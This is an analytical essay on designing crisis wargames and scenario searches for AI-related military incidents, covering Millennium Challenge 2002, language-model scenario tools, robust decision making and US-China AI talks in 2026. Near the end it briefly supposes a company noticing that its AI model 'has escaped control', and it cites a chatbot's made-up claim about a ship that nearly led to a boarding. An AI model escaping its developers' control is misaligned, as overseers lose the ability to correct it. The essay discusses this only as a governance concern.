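The best-documented case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise that commentators recalled during the war with Iran. The US Joint Forces Command ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002 with 13,500 personnel, combining live manoeuvres with computer simulation. In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force called Blue tested new ideas about fighting quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played its opponent, a rogue commander in the south of a country called Red.

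Van Riper attacked first, partly from commercial ships, and defeated the American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). The controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious vessel. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper complained that the controllers had chosen the losses so that Blue could carry on.

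From 29 July the exercise director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red's air-defence units had to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and strike them. Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, so the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to find the Red commander, and the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

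General William Kernan, who led the command, gave its side at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, but he said the ships had been unrealistically close to shore. Shipping rules confined the live ships to certain lanes there, and the software moved the simulated ships to the same positions, whereas the navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. Operators had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. The landings could not wait because transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Kernan said that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise, and he denied that anyone had fixed the result in advance.

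Both accounts can be largely true. Kernan gives good reasons to doubt that a real fleet would have sunk so easily. Van Riper's report partly answers one of them. The retired naval officer who assessed the damage repeated the count without any hits from air-launched missiles, which Blue's simulated defences could not stop, and this saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The recount does not address the ships' position. Kernan's timetable may also explain the scripted surrender, but an outcome the organisers wrote can't support the ideas they were testing.

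Refloating the fleet was reasonable, since 13,500 people would otherwise have had little to do. The organisers could have ended the first run, recorded its result and the reasons to doubt it, and started a second run with the ships further out. Kernan said he would prefer to test such ideas in simulation, where organisers can stop, reset and try again without wasting troops' time. The leader of the opposing team should also have the right to attach a dissent to the published results. Van Riper's report stayed secret until 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it.

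These measures take time and may embarrass the sponsor, who might not pay for another game. But hiding a bad result does harm too. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) compares Millennium Challenge 2002 with a Japanese game before the Battle of Midway, in which umpires cancelled the sinking of several carriers. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the exercise as the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's ideas so far. But according to Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, the command's credibility never recovered, though Anderson had played on Van Riper's side.

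### The same people, the same assumptions

Umpires never get to rule on some paths, because designers and players share an assumption that excludes them. The controllers of Millennium Challenge believed that once bombing had destroyed Red's main network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper had planned for Red to use couriers instead, and to direct aircraft on the runway with flashing lights. By his account, the controllers stopped treating Red as a mirror image of Blue only after detailed briefings.

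The organisers of Intelligence Rising, a game in which governments and technology companies compete to develop advanced AI, have been unusually open about this problem. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects three facilitators' impressions of 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The three are the same gender, are close in age and have similar academic affiliations. They also helped design the game and write the study. Most players were young, well educated, affluent and from Europe or North America. They were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, although the facilitators are not sure that this comfort made their portrayals more accurate. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to one of the other.

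The game also left start-ups out of its main players, although they were visible at the time. Those players are governments and large companies, and start-ups appear only as outside shocks. The facilitators concede that small start-ups went on to develop the most innovative AI.

In 2020 the designers made technology advance faster in the game than they thought likely, partly to jolt the players, and the faster timetable turned out to be closer to what happened. One lucky exaggeration is weak evidence, but running one version of a game at a pace its designers consider too fast takes almost no extra effort, and it protects against the possibility that they have all underestimated how fast technology will advance.

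Gruetzemacher and colleagues want teams in other parts of the world to build and run their own games. For a military crisis, this could mean asking a second team to write its scenarios before it sees the first team's. Foreign specialists could play their own governments. Engineers and database staff could explain how the systems fail, and someone should explain how the simulation software fails too, since nobody in Millennium Challenge noticed that the software had moved the fleet until Red attacked.

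The evidence that mixing participants helps is mostly impressions. The facilitators noticed that players with technical backgrounds concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business talked about governance and markets. They did not measure whether mixed groups found more paths. Mixed groups are also hard to arrange, because cleared engineers are scarce and a government will not show a foreign guest how its warning system fails. Foreign participants could instead write and play an unclassified version, and cleared staff could then work out which of its paths the real systems would allow.

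### A time to fight the scenario

Organisers often ask participants to accept a scenario's premises. The Institute for Security and Technology told its workshop on nuclear command not to "fight the scenario", citing limits of time and classification. The rule is sensible during play, since one expert who refuses to accept the opening event can use up the whole morning. But participants who object to a premise are often describing a future that the scenario left out. In the border game, for example, an officer's objection could reveal the missing radio call.

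A separate session after play can collect these objections. The organisers list the premises, such as "the drone cannot see through the cloud" and "the minister is available", and each participant picks the one they think least likely to hold and describes what would happen if it were false. Participants should write their answers before anyone speaks, so that they do not just follow the most senior person. The session might take two hours, and the organisers would then have to write some new scenarios or explain why they had not.

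Organisers shouldn't accept every objection from players. Players of Intelligence Rising often resisted a future in which one company becomes rich enough to dominate the world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues can't tell whether this was sound judgement about markets or a failure to imagine something unfamiliar, and they point out that the East India Company once dominated much of its world. When organisers can't tell whether an objection is sound, they can keep both versions of the scenario.

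### Players who feel they must act

Officials who give up a day to attend a crisis game expect to do something in it. League and Dawson write in their War on the Rocks essay that games give players "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality". They do not measure the bias, and in Schelling's experience cautious officials ignored the control team's provocations, which suggests that it is not universal. But the rules of a game can produce the same effect even when the players have no such bias.

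Millennium Challenge restricted the options of both sides. Red's commander, Van Riper, offered talks and a ceasefire, but Blue rebuffed every offer. He accepts that the organisers could not have let negotiations succeed, since they needed a war to test their ideas. But because talks could not even begin, his character concluded that he had to strike first. On the American side, Kernan explained that real commanders facing a chemical attack on the landing area would have waited for the weather to clear the chemicals or looked for another place to land. The exercise had no time to wait and no other training area, so the controllers stopped Red from using chemical weapons there.

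Waiting is a real option only if organisers let it change the situation. If a commander waits an hour, the clock should move forward an hour, new information should arrive, and the other side should be able to use the time too. In the border game, the cloud should lift in some versions, because a player who knows that a second look never helps has no reason to wait for one.

Scoring also affects what an exercise misses. Payne's rules, for example, penalised concessions. A fairer rule might reward each side for keeping what it most needs, whether by fighting or settling. Organisers can also overcorrect. In the Arctic game, instructions that penalised escalation helped to produce a Russia that specialists found too rational. The safest course is to play the same crisis under two scoring rules and see which results occur under both.

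Some of these runs will end with little happening, which is awkward when a minister has set aside an afternoon to take part. But moving the clock forward takes only a minute, and the quiet endings are useful because they show what stopped the crisis.

### Stories that sound too likely

A detailed story helps people take a neglected danger seriously, but it can also make the danger seem more likely than it is and distract them from less dramatic ways the same disaster could happen.

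In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations that year. The invasion and suspension together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because every future with both events includes the suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

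The invasion explained the break, and that made the whole story easier to believe. Crisis scenarios consist largely of such explanations. "An AI error leads to a naval clash" covers many possible events. "A chatbot misreads a cargo list, marines board the ship and a sailor panics" is only one of them, but it may sound more probable.

The way a question is worded makes a large difference to people's answers. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65 percent of the students gave a higher one. When the researchers asked instead how many of 100 men fit each description, the share making this error fell to 25 percent. It fell to 11 percent when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

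Organisers can apply this by giving the players the full story and giving a separate panel only a bare list of events. The panel then estimates how many of 100 comparable crises would include each event, starting with the broadest. The estimates are still guesses, because the data about AI crises is still missing, but they should be more consistent with one another. This requires a second group of experts who have not heard the story.

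Asking participants for "surprising" futures may draw out a wider range than asking for "plausible" ones. Many organisers ask only for "plausible" futures and think that leaving probability out avoids the problem. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed 264 online participants diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and deaths from COVID-19, then asked for a high and a low future value that would be "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". For house prices, the gap between the two values averaged roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was small for house prices and not statistically significant for COVID-19 deaths, whereas "surprising" produced a wider range in both tasks.

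Changing one word is about the easiest remedy available. But the participants were not experts, and the researchers measured how extreme their numbers were, not how accurate. A higher house price is also a more extreme version of a familiar event, while a crisis planner needs to think of unfamiliar kinds of events. The experiment would be worth repeating with planners who write scenarios instead of numbers.

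It is also unclear whether writing scenarios makes people more or less confident. Phadnis et al. (2017) found only three experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all on students, and the two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions.

### Searching instead of brainstorming

Groups that brainstorm tend to stay close to their first ideas. Three systematic methods force them to look elsewhere.

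Morphological analysis starts with a list of factors and the values each can take, and then considers every combination. Suppose the designers of the border game choose four factors with three values each, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. They first strike out pairs of values that can't occur together, such as a severed telephone line and a live call between the two leaders. Checking pairs is much less work than checking whole scenarios. Ten factors with three values each give 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs.

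Nobody will play 81 games, but software testers have a way to choose a few that cover a lot. These nine scenarios include every pair of values at least once:

| Scenario | AI error | Contact with the other side | Time to decide | Who is watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong label | Open | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| 2 | Wrong label | Slow | 1 hour | An ally |
| 3 | Wrong label | Cut | 1 day | The press |
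| 4 | Missed vehicle | Open | 1 hour | The press |
| 5 | Missed vehicle | Slow | 1 day | Nobody |
| 6 | Missed vehicle | Cut | 10 minutes | An ally |
| 7 | Vehicle counted twice | Open | 1 day | An ally |
| 8 | Vehicle counted twice | Slow | 10 minutes | The press |
| 9 | Vehicle counted twice | Cut | 1 hour | Nobody |

A designer working from memory would probably write something like the first scenario several times and never think of the fifth, in which the software misses a vehicle and an army has a full day to worsen the crisis. The set can still miss a disaster that requires three particular values at once, because there is only a one in three chance that any of the nine scenarios contains all three. The method also can't supply a fifth factor that nobody listed.

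Working backwards is better at finding factors. The group begins with a disaster, for example American marines killing Chinese sailors during a boarding, and asks what must have been true just before it. The marines must have been on the ship, and someone must have believed there was a reason to send them. That belief could come from a claim a chatbot made up, an old record, a forged message or a correct report about a different ship. Only the first is an AI error, so a group that started from AI errors would have missed the others. A diagram of these routes to the disaster also shows where one safeguard would block several of them. For example, a careful check before boarding might catch all four. The method's weakness is that people have to name the disaster first, and they tend to choose famous ones.

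Scenario discovery leaves the search to a computer. Analysts build a model of a crisis, run it thousands of times with different assumptions, and use an algorithm to find a simple description of what the runs that end badly have in common. For example, they might run a model of two countries' warning systems 10,000 times and find that 1,000 runs end in war. The algorithm might then pick out 900 runs in which a human check takes more than 40 minutes and the rival reacts in less than 30. If 720 of those runs end in war, the description covers 72 percent of all the wars, and 80 percent of the runs that fit it end in war, compared with 10 percent of all runs.

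The analysts now know which combination of delays to write a scenario about, and it may surprise them that neither delay is dangerous alone. They cannot conclude that war has a 10 percent probability, because they chose the assumptions to cover a wide range, not by how likely each one is. They also need a believable model of how governments react to AI failures, and nobody has yet tested one against real crises. The method could work well for two automated systems with known rules, but its results for a frightened cabinet depend on what the programmers assumed about fear.

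### Can a language model write the missing scenarios?

Language models can produce scenarios and injects faster than a committee can, but whether they produce different ones is a harder question. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, have used Snow Globe, a system in which language models can advise players, play opponents and invent new events in response to the players' decisions. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which six people worked on a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants.

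Three-quarters of those who answered a survey afterwards said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so it seems that only four people answered and three said yes. A suggestion can also be new to one player and obvious to another. Brennan and colleagues had no group without assistants and did not compare the assistants' ideas with those of human colleagues, so their game can't show whether the model widened the search more than another person would have.

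Their experience gives some reason to worry about variety. In a trial before the game, the team gave each participant a personalised assistant and was surprised by how similarly the assistants behaved. The smaller model used in testing also kept drifting towards diplomatic negotiation, even when that didn't fit its assigned personality. For the April game the team used a larger model, GPT-4o, with six deliberately contrasting personalities, from "Pacifist" to "Aggressor", and their responses were distinct. This is more encouraging than the earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which teams of simulated pacifists and sociopaths made much the same decisions. But even if assigning different personalities varies a model's advice about a given crisis, the model may still generate similar crises when asked to invent them.

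A fair test would give the same brief to a group of officials, a language model and a group using the model. Judges who do not know the source of each scenario would group those that describe the same path and count the paths. Suppose the model writes 200 scenarios that cover 15 paths, and the officials write 20 that cover 12, including five the model missed. The model would have produced ten times as many scenarios but only three more paths, and leaving out the officials would lose five. Until someone runs such a test with crisis planners, it makes sense to have people write their own list first and then use several models to look for missing paths. A model's list takes little effort to produce, but a person still has to read it and reject the nonsense.

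### When to stop

These methods can produce scenarios indefinitely, and no list can be shown to be complete, so organisers need some other rule for when to stop. The most useful one is to stop when new scenarios no longer change the decision.

The organisers first have to write down the decision. Suppose a ministry must choose between requiring a photograph with every AI alert, requiring a call to the other side before any troops move, and doing both. The organisers record which option they currently prefer and what would change their minds. After each batch of scenarios, they check whether their preference has changed. A tenth scenario about a mislabelled lorry may not change it even if every detail is new, while a single scenario about a severed telephone line could.

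Even after 20 scenarios in a row change nothing, the chance that the next one will change something could still be as high as 14 percent. At that chance, 20 scenarios in a row would change nothing about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 60 in a row, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 5 percent. Like the estimates from repeated runs, these limits don't apply to scenarios from a different team.

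For that reason the last batch should come from somewhere new, such as an outside team, the engineers or a search backwards from a different disaster. The organisers carry on if it changes the decision. Otherwise, they can weigh the effort of another batch against the benefit of a better decision. A ministry choosing the wording of an alert may reasonably stop after a week, because it can revise the wording next month, but one that is about to let software fire without a human order should keep looking for much longer.

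## How should governments act on incomplete scenarios?

Even after a long search for scenarios, a ministry has to act on a list that may have gaps. In the reply to Sisson, Sun recommends a hybrid approach in which governments first make rules for AI applications that are mature and close to deployment, while they keep monitoring emerging technologies and adjust their priorities as those develop.

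### Govern what is ready and watch the rest

This approach does not use probabilities, and it gives negotiators something concrete to discuss. A government knows which systems its own forces will receive next year and can often find out roughly what a rival is testing. It knows much less about what either side will have in ten years.

The hybrid's main weakness is the one Sun sees in ranking by maturity, that an immature technology may suddenly "leapfrog" into use. Governments get years of warning about another country's new warship because shipyards are hard to hide, but they get much less warning about software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) points out that private companies drive most AI research for commercial purposes, and that the US government is not the main builder. An analyst can start using a chatbot to assess intelligence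 as soon as they have an account. The false report about the Chinese ship came from a chatbot, yet none of the five exercises with human players gave them an AI adviser.

People can also start using a familiar tool for an unfamiliar job. The Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable with more than 60 specialists in February 2026, and one of the options it drew up afterwards is a set of "firebreaks". A tool adopted for support work, such as sorting images, could not be moved to riskier functions without a new review, tests and authorisation. This would improve the hybrid, because the review would depend on what a system does as well as how new it is. Such a change would be hard to notice, though, because an analyst can give a chatbot a new job just by typing a different question.

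Sun would also match the amount of human control to the task. People would always control or supervise nuclear command and the identification of targets for lethal attacks. Some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually run without constant human control if they are reliable and investigators can trace what they did. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship is a reason for caution even with these systems, because being able to trace the chatbot's error would not have prevented a gunfight.

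### A policy that does tolerably in many futures

Robust decision making, a method associated with RAND, starts with policies rather than dangers. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes a process in which analysts propose a policy, search for groups of futures in which it does badly, and then weigh the tradeoffs of protecting against them. Analysts can use scenario discovery for the search.

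Governments can compare policies by regret, which is how much more a policy loses in a scenario than the best available policy would have lost. In a hypothetical example, a ministry can afford only one of two policies. Policy A fixes the failure at the top of the ministry's list, software that mislabels vehicles. Policy B requires a human pause before any use of force and sets up a hotline to the rival. Losses are on a scale from 0 to 10.

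| Scenario | A loses | B loses | A's regret | B's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software mislabels a vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2. Two alert systems provoke each other | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. A forged message reports an attack | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| **Maximum regret** | | | **4** | **3** |

A ministry that wants to keep its maximum regret low would choose B because, although B is never excellent, it never does much worse than A.

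Now suppose someone thinks of a fourth scenario, in which the rival really does launch a surprise attack and the human pause delays the defence. A loses 2 and B loses 9, so B's regret is 7. This becomes B's new maximum, while A's is still 4. The first three scenarios haven't changed, but A is now the better choice because B was robust only across those three.

The result also depends on the decision rule. If the ministry counts any loss up to 5 as tolerable, B's loss is tolerable in three of the four scenarios and A's in only two, so B remains ahead. Maximum regret ignores how likely each scenario is, which makes it usable when nobody knows the probabilities but also lets one very improbable scenario determine the choice. If the first three scenarios are equally likely, A has the lower expected loss only if the probability of the surprise attack is above about 19 percent. Ministers who cannot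 estimate that probability may still agree that it is well below 19 percent.

After finding where B fails, analysts using robust decision making would try to repair it, for example by letting a ship's crew shoot down incoming missiles without a pause. This policy, C, might lose 4, 5, 6 and 4 in the four scenarios. It does slightly worse than B in the second and third because a false alarm could now lead a crew to fire. Its regrets are 3, 1, 1 and 2, so its maximum regret of 3 is lower than that of either A or B. The fourth scenario was useful mainly because it led to a better policy, and a fifth might do the same.

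*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions that armed forces should buy. Planners can model how quickly a given war would use up missiles, but the losses in a table like this one would have to come from expert judgement. It would be sensible to check whether the choice would stay the same if each number were off by one or two, because the margin between A and B in the first three scenarios is a single point.

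### Do "no-regrets" measures have costs?

A measure with literally no regrets would be the best choice in every scenario, including those nobody has imagined. Kahl uses "no-regrets" more loosely, for steps that the United States and China could take without first agreeing on which dangers matter most. Kahl's reply to Sisson lists eight. Each has a possible cost:

| Kahl's proposal | Possible cost |
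|---|---|
| A shared classification of failures and incidents | The entries may show which failures each side has experienced |
| Shared definitions of dangerous AI-enabled actions | A state can act just below the agreed line |
| An exchange of testing principles, but not code | A rival may work out what the tests fail to cover |
| Advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled forces, and a report afterwards | Spies learn when to look, and an attack could begin under cover of an exercise |
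| Standard procedures for communicating about unintended effects | A state can call a deliberate attack an accident |
| Protection of official channels against synthetic media | A genuine warning may fail the check and arrive late |
| Human authorisation for any use of weapons in routine encounters | A crew may react too late to a real attack |
| A pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command | The pledge is hard to verify, and may protect satellites that also serve conventional forces |

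"Low-regrets" would be a more accurate name. The classification and the testing principles can stay general enough to reveal little. The rule on human authorisation could be a serious disadvantage in a surprise attack, but its benefit is also large, because an unintended shot between two warships is one of the most direct routes to a crisis.

The strongest argument for such measures is that they do not depend on knowing the cause. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that people cannot foresee every way in which failures will interact in a complex system, so some accidents are inevitable. He was most worried about systems with little slack, in which people have no time to understand one failure before it causes the next. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies his argument to AI, mainly in the economy, and recommends investing in the ability to withstand and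 recover from accidents.

More time to decide provides some of that slack. A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable said that responding slowly to a nuclear escalation can help calm it, because people have time to talk. But the American and Chinese armed forces are both under pressure to act faster. The Pentagon has an "AI-first" strategy, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries.

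An order to wait may also fail if commanders expect to lose their weapons while they wait, and AI that helps an attacker find hidden missiles would make that fear more reasonable. Spreading forces out to survive a first strike may therefore gain more time than such an order would. But a rival could mistake the dispersal for preparation for war.

Verified communication channels would help with a forged order, a misread exercise or a runaway drone. The two governments could agree on a code, or on calling back at a known number, and regular tests would make genuine messages less likely to fail the check. The larger problem is that a government may refuse to answer, which makes a hotline least useful in political crises, when leaders are most tempted to cut it off. China suspended military channels with the United States in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker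 of the House of Representatives. The two countries agreed to restore them only in November 2023, and communication remained limited, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*.

Governments need more than a telephone line to notify each other of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would each first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff. Armed forces would also need their own reporting system. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission set up by the Dutch government, recommends one that records malfunctions and strange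 behaviour as they happen, and notes that militaries already have such procedures for other equipment.

Whatever the threshold for notification, a government can't report an error it hasn't noticed. Until officials re-examined the intelligence about the Chinese ship, the Americans could have told Beijing only that they were about to board. A message about the error would have been useful after a boarding, if China had believed it.

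Trump and Xi have moved towards an agreement on human authorisation, though perhaps not the one Kahl proposed. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said, more broadly, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reports Xi saying only that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

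Kahl's pledge covers routine encounters, such as one ship shadowing another, and requires a person to approve any use of weapons. A ship's defence system that fired on a fishing boat by itself would break that pledge, but it might not break a rule about major operations, because nobody had launched one. The word "involved" is also weak, since it could describe a person who switched the system on a week earlier. The stricter rule would do little harm in most encounters, because ships that follow each other every week rarely need to fire within seconds. It would do the most harm if an attack were at first disguised as a routine encounter, so an exception for incoming missiles may be necessary.

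### Warning signs

A government that expects gaps in its list should decide in advance what would make it look again. If it waits for a crisis, officials who are used to a system will find reasons to think that each new problem is minor. A useful warning sign is something people can observe, with a trigger that starts a review and a named person who has to carry it out. For example:

| Warning sign | Possible trigger | First step |
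|---|---|---|
| A tool takes on a riskier job | Analysts ask a program for summarising reports to propose targets | Stop the new use until testers have examined it |
| Human checks become a formality | Officers spend under a minute on half of the recommendations | Cut the number of recommendations or add staff |
| Errors become more frequent | Ten logged errors in a month, when four is normal | Look for a common cause |
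| The crisis channel weakens | Nobody answers a test call within 15 minutes | Agree on a second route |
| An event fits no scenario | Planners cannot match a near miss to anything on their list | Write new scenarios and compare the policies again |

The last sign is particularly valuable because it doesn't require anyone to predict what will happen. It depends on people reporting near misses honestly, which they are less likely to do if a report can end their career.

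Triggers also cause false alarms. If errors occur at random at an average rate of four a month, a trigger set at eight a month would start an unnecessary review about once every 20 months, and one set at ten would do so about once every ten years. But if the true rate doubled to eight a month, the lower trigger would take about two months on average to detect the change, and the higher one about three and a half. An occasional unnecessary review is acceptable if it takes two analysts a week, but may not be if it grounds a fleet of drones.

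Logs record only the errors that someone notices. If officers stop checking an AI system's recommendations, the number of logged errors will fall, and the system will seem to be improving. Inspectors can guard against this by checking a random sample of recommendations themselves.

### Should rivals rehearse a crisis together?

Sun proposes joint crisis simulations, along with advance notice of AI deployments and reports after operations, to increase transparency and reduce suspicion. Joint simulations would also help because earlier exercises had to rely on American specialists, scripts or software to play China. Chinese officials could correct mistakes about China that more games in Washington would not reveal, and American officials could correct mistakes about the United States in Beijing's games. Liao told VOA that governments still lack concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could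 start or prolong a war, and that they should do this "homework before paying a terrible price".

One objection to joint exercises is that players may reveal weaknesses. An American officer who hesitates when a satellite link fails shows the Chinese team which link to attack. Using invented countries and equipment reduces this risk, but players still bring their real habits. They probably have to reveal something for the exercise to teach anything.

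Deception is harder to deal with. China's team might threaten to fire much earlier than China really would, to make the Americans more cautious, or act with great restraint to make them careless. The Americans could do the same, and neither side could tell from the game alone whether the other was being deceptive. The results of a joint exercise are therefore poor evidence of what either government would do in a war.

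An exercise can also create false confidence. ARI, an American AI policy group, warns of "negative learning", in which participants learn the wrong lessons from imperfect exercises. Two delegations that settle an invented incident in an afternoon, with interpreters present and no casualties, may conclude that the real channel works. If leaders then take more risks at sea because they trust the channel, the exercise has made a crisis more likely.

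These objections apply much less to exercises that test procedures. In one such exercise, an American duty officer might have to tell a Chinese counterpart that a drone has lost contact and is flying towards the coast. The organisers would measure how long the message takes to reach someone with authority, then ask the sender what it meant and the receiver what they understood. Their answers would reveal a misunderstanding about the word "unauthorised", and neither side would have to disclose how its drones work or when it would go to war. Some of the calls should come at night and without warning, and some should fail, so that participants don't become overconfident.

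A good procedural exercise could remove some simple reasons for failure, but it would not show that leaders will pick up the telephone in a real crisis. The two countries could begin with invented incidents and no classified information.

### Where contacts stand in late 2026

The United States and China have resumed official contacts on AI after a long break. They held their first official talks in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. It considers the most significant step to be the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another official dialogue.

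At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The announcement left out most of the decisions that would make the channel useful. It did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information the countries would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

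On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would continue in Shenzhen and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kahl's testing proposal is similar but concerns military systems. Washington will limit what it shares. "I'm not looking to open it up," Trump said after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* adds that the lack of private-sector involvement raises doubts about the alert system. This gap is serious because a company may be the first to notice that its model has escaped control.

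Military contacts have also increased. In September, the commander of China's forces facing Taiwan met the head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, ending a two-year freeze in talks at that level, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how both sides had followed their existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air. These annual reviews would be a natural place to add Kahl's rule on human authorisation, since the officers already discuss the encounters it would cover.

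China announced in September that it would sign a broader military memorandum with the United States on crisis communication and prevention, but Diário de Notícias notes that the American statements after the summit did not mention it. Kommersant, summarising reporting by the South China Morning Post, says that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the memorandum should cover. Experts it cites think the existing arrangements suit accidental collisions but are inadequate for a major crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. By early December the two militaries were still working on the text.

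None of these announcements includes a joint simulation. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has tried scenario exercises, but those cannot test whether an official duty officer would answer the phone.
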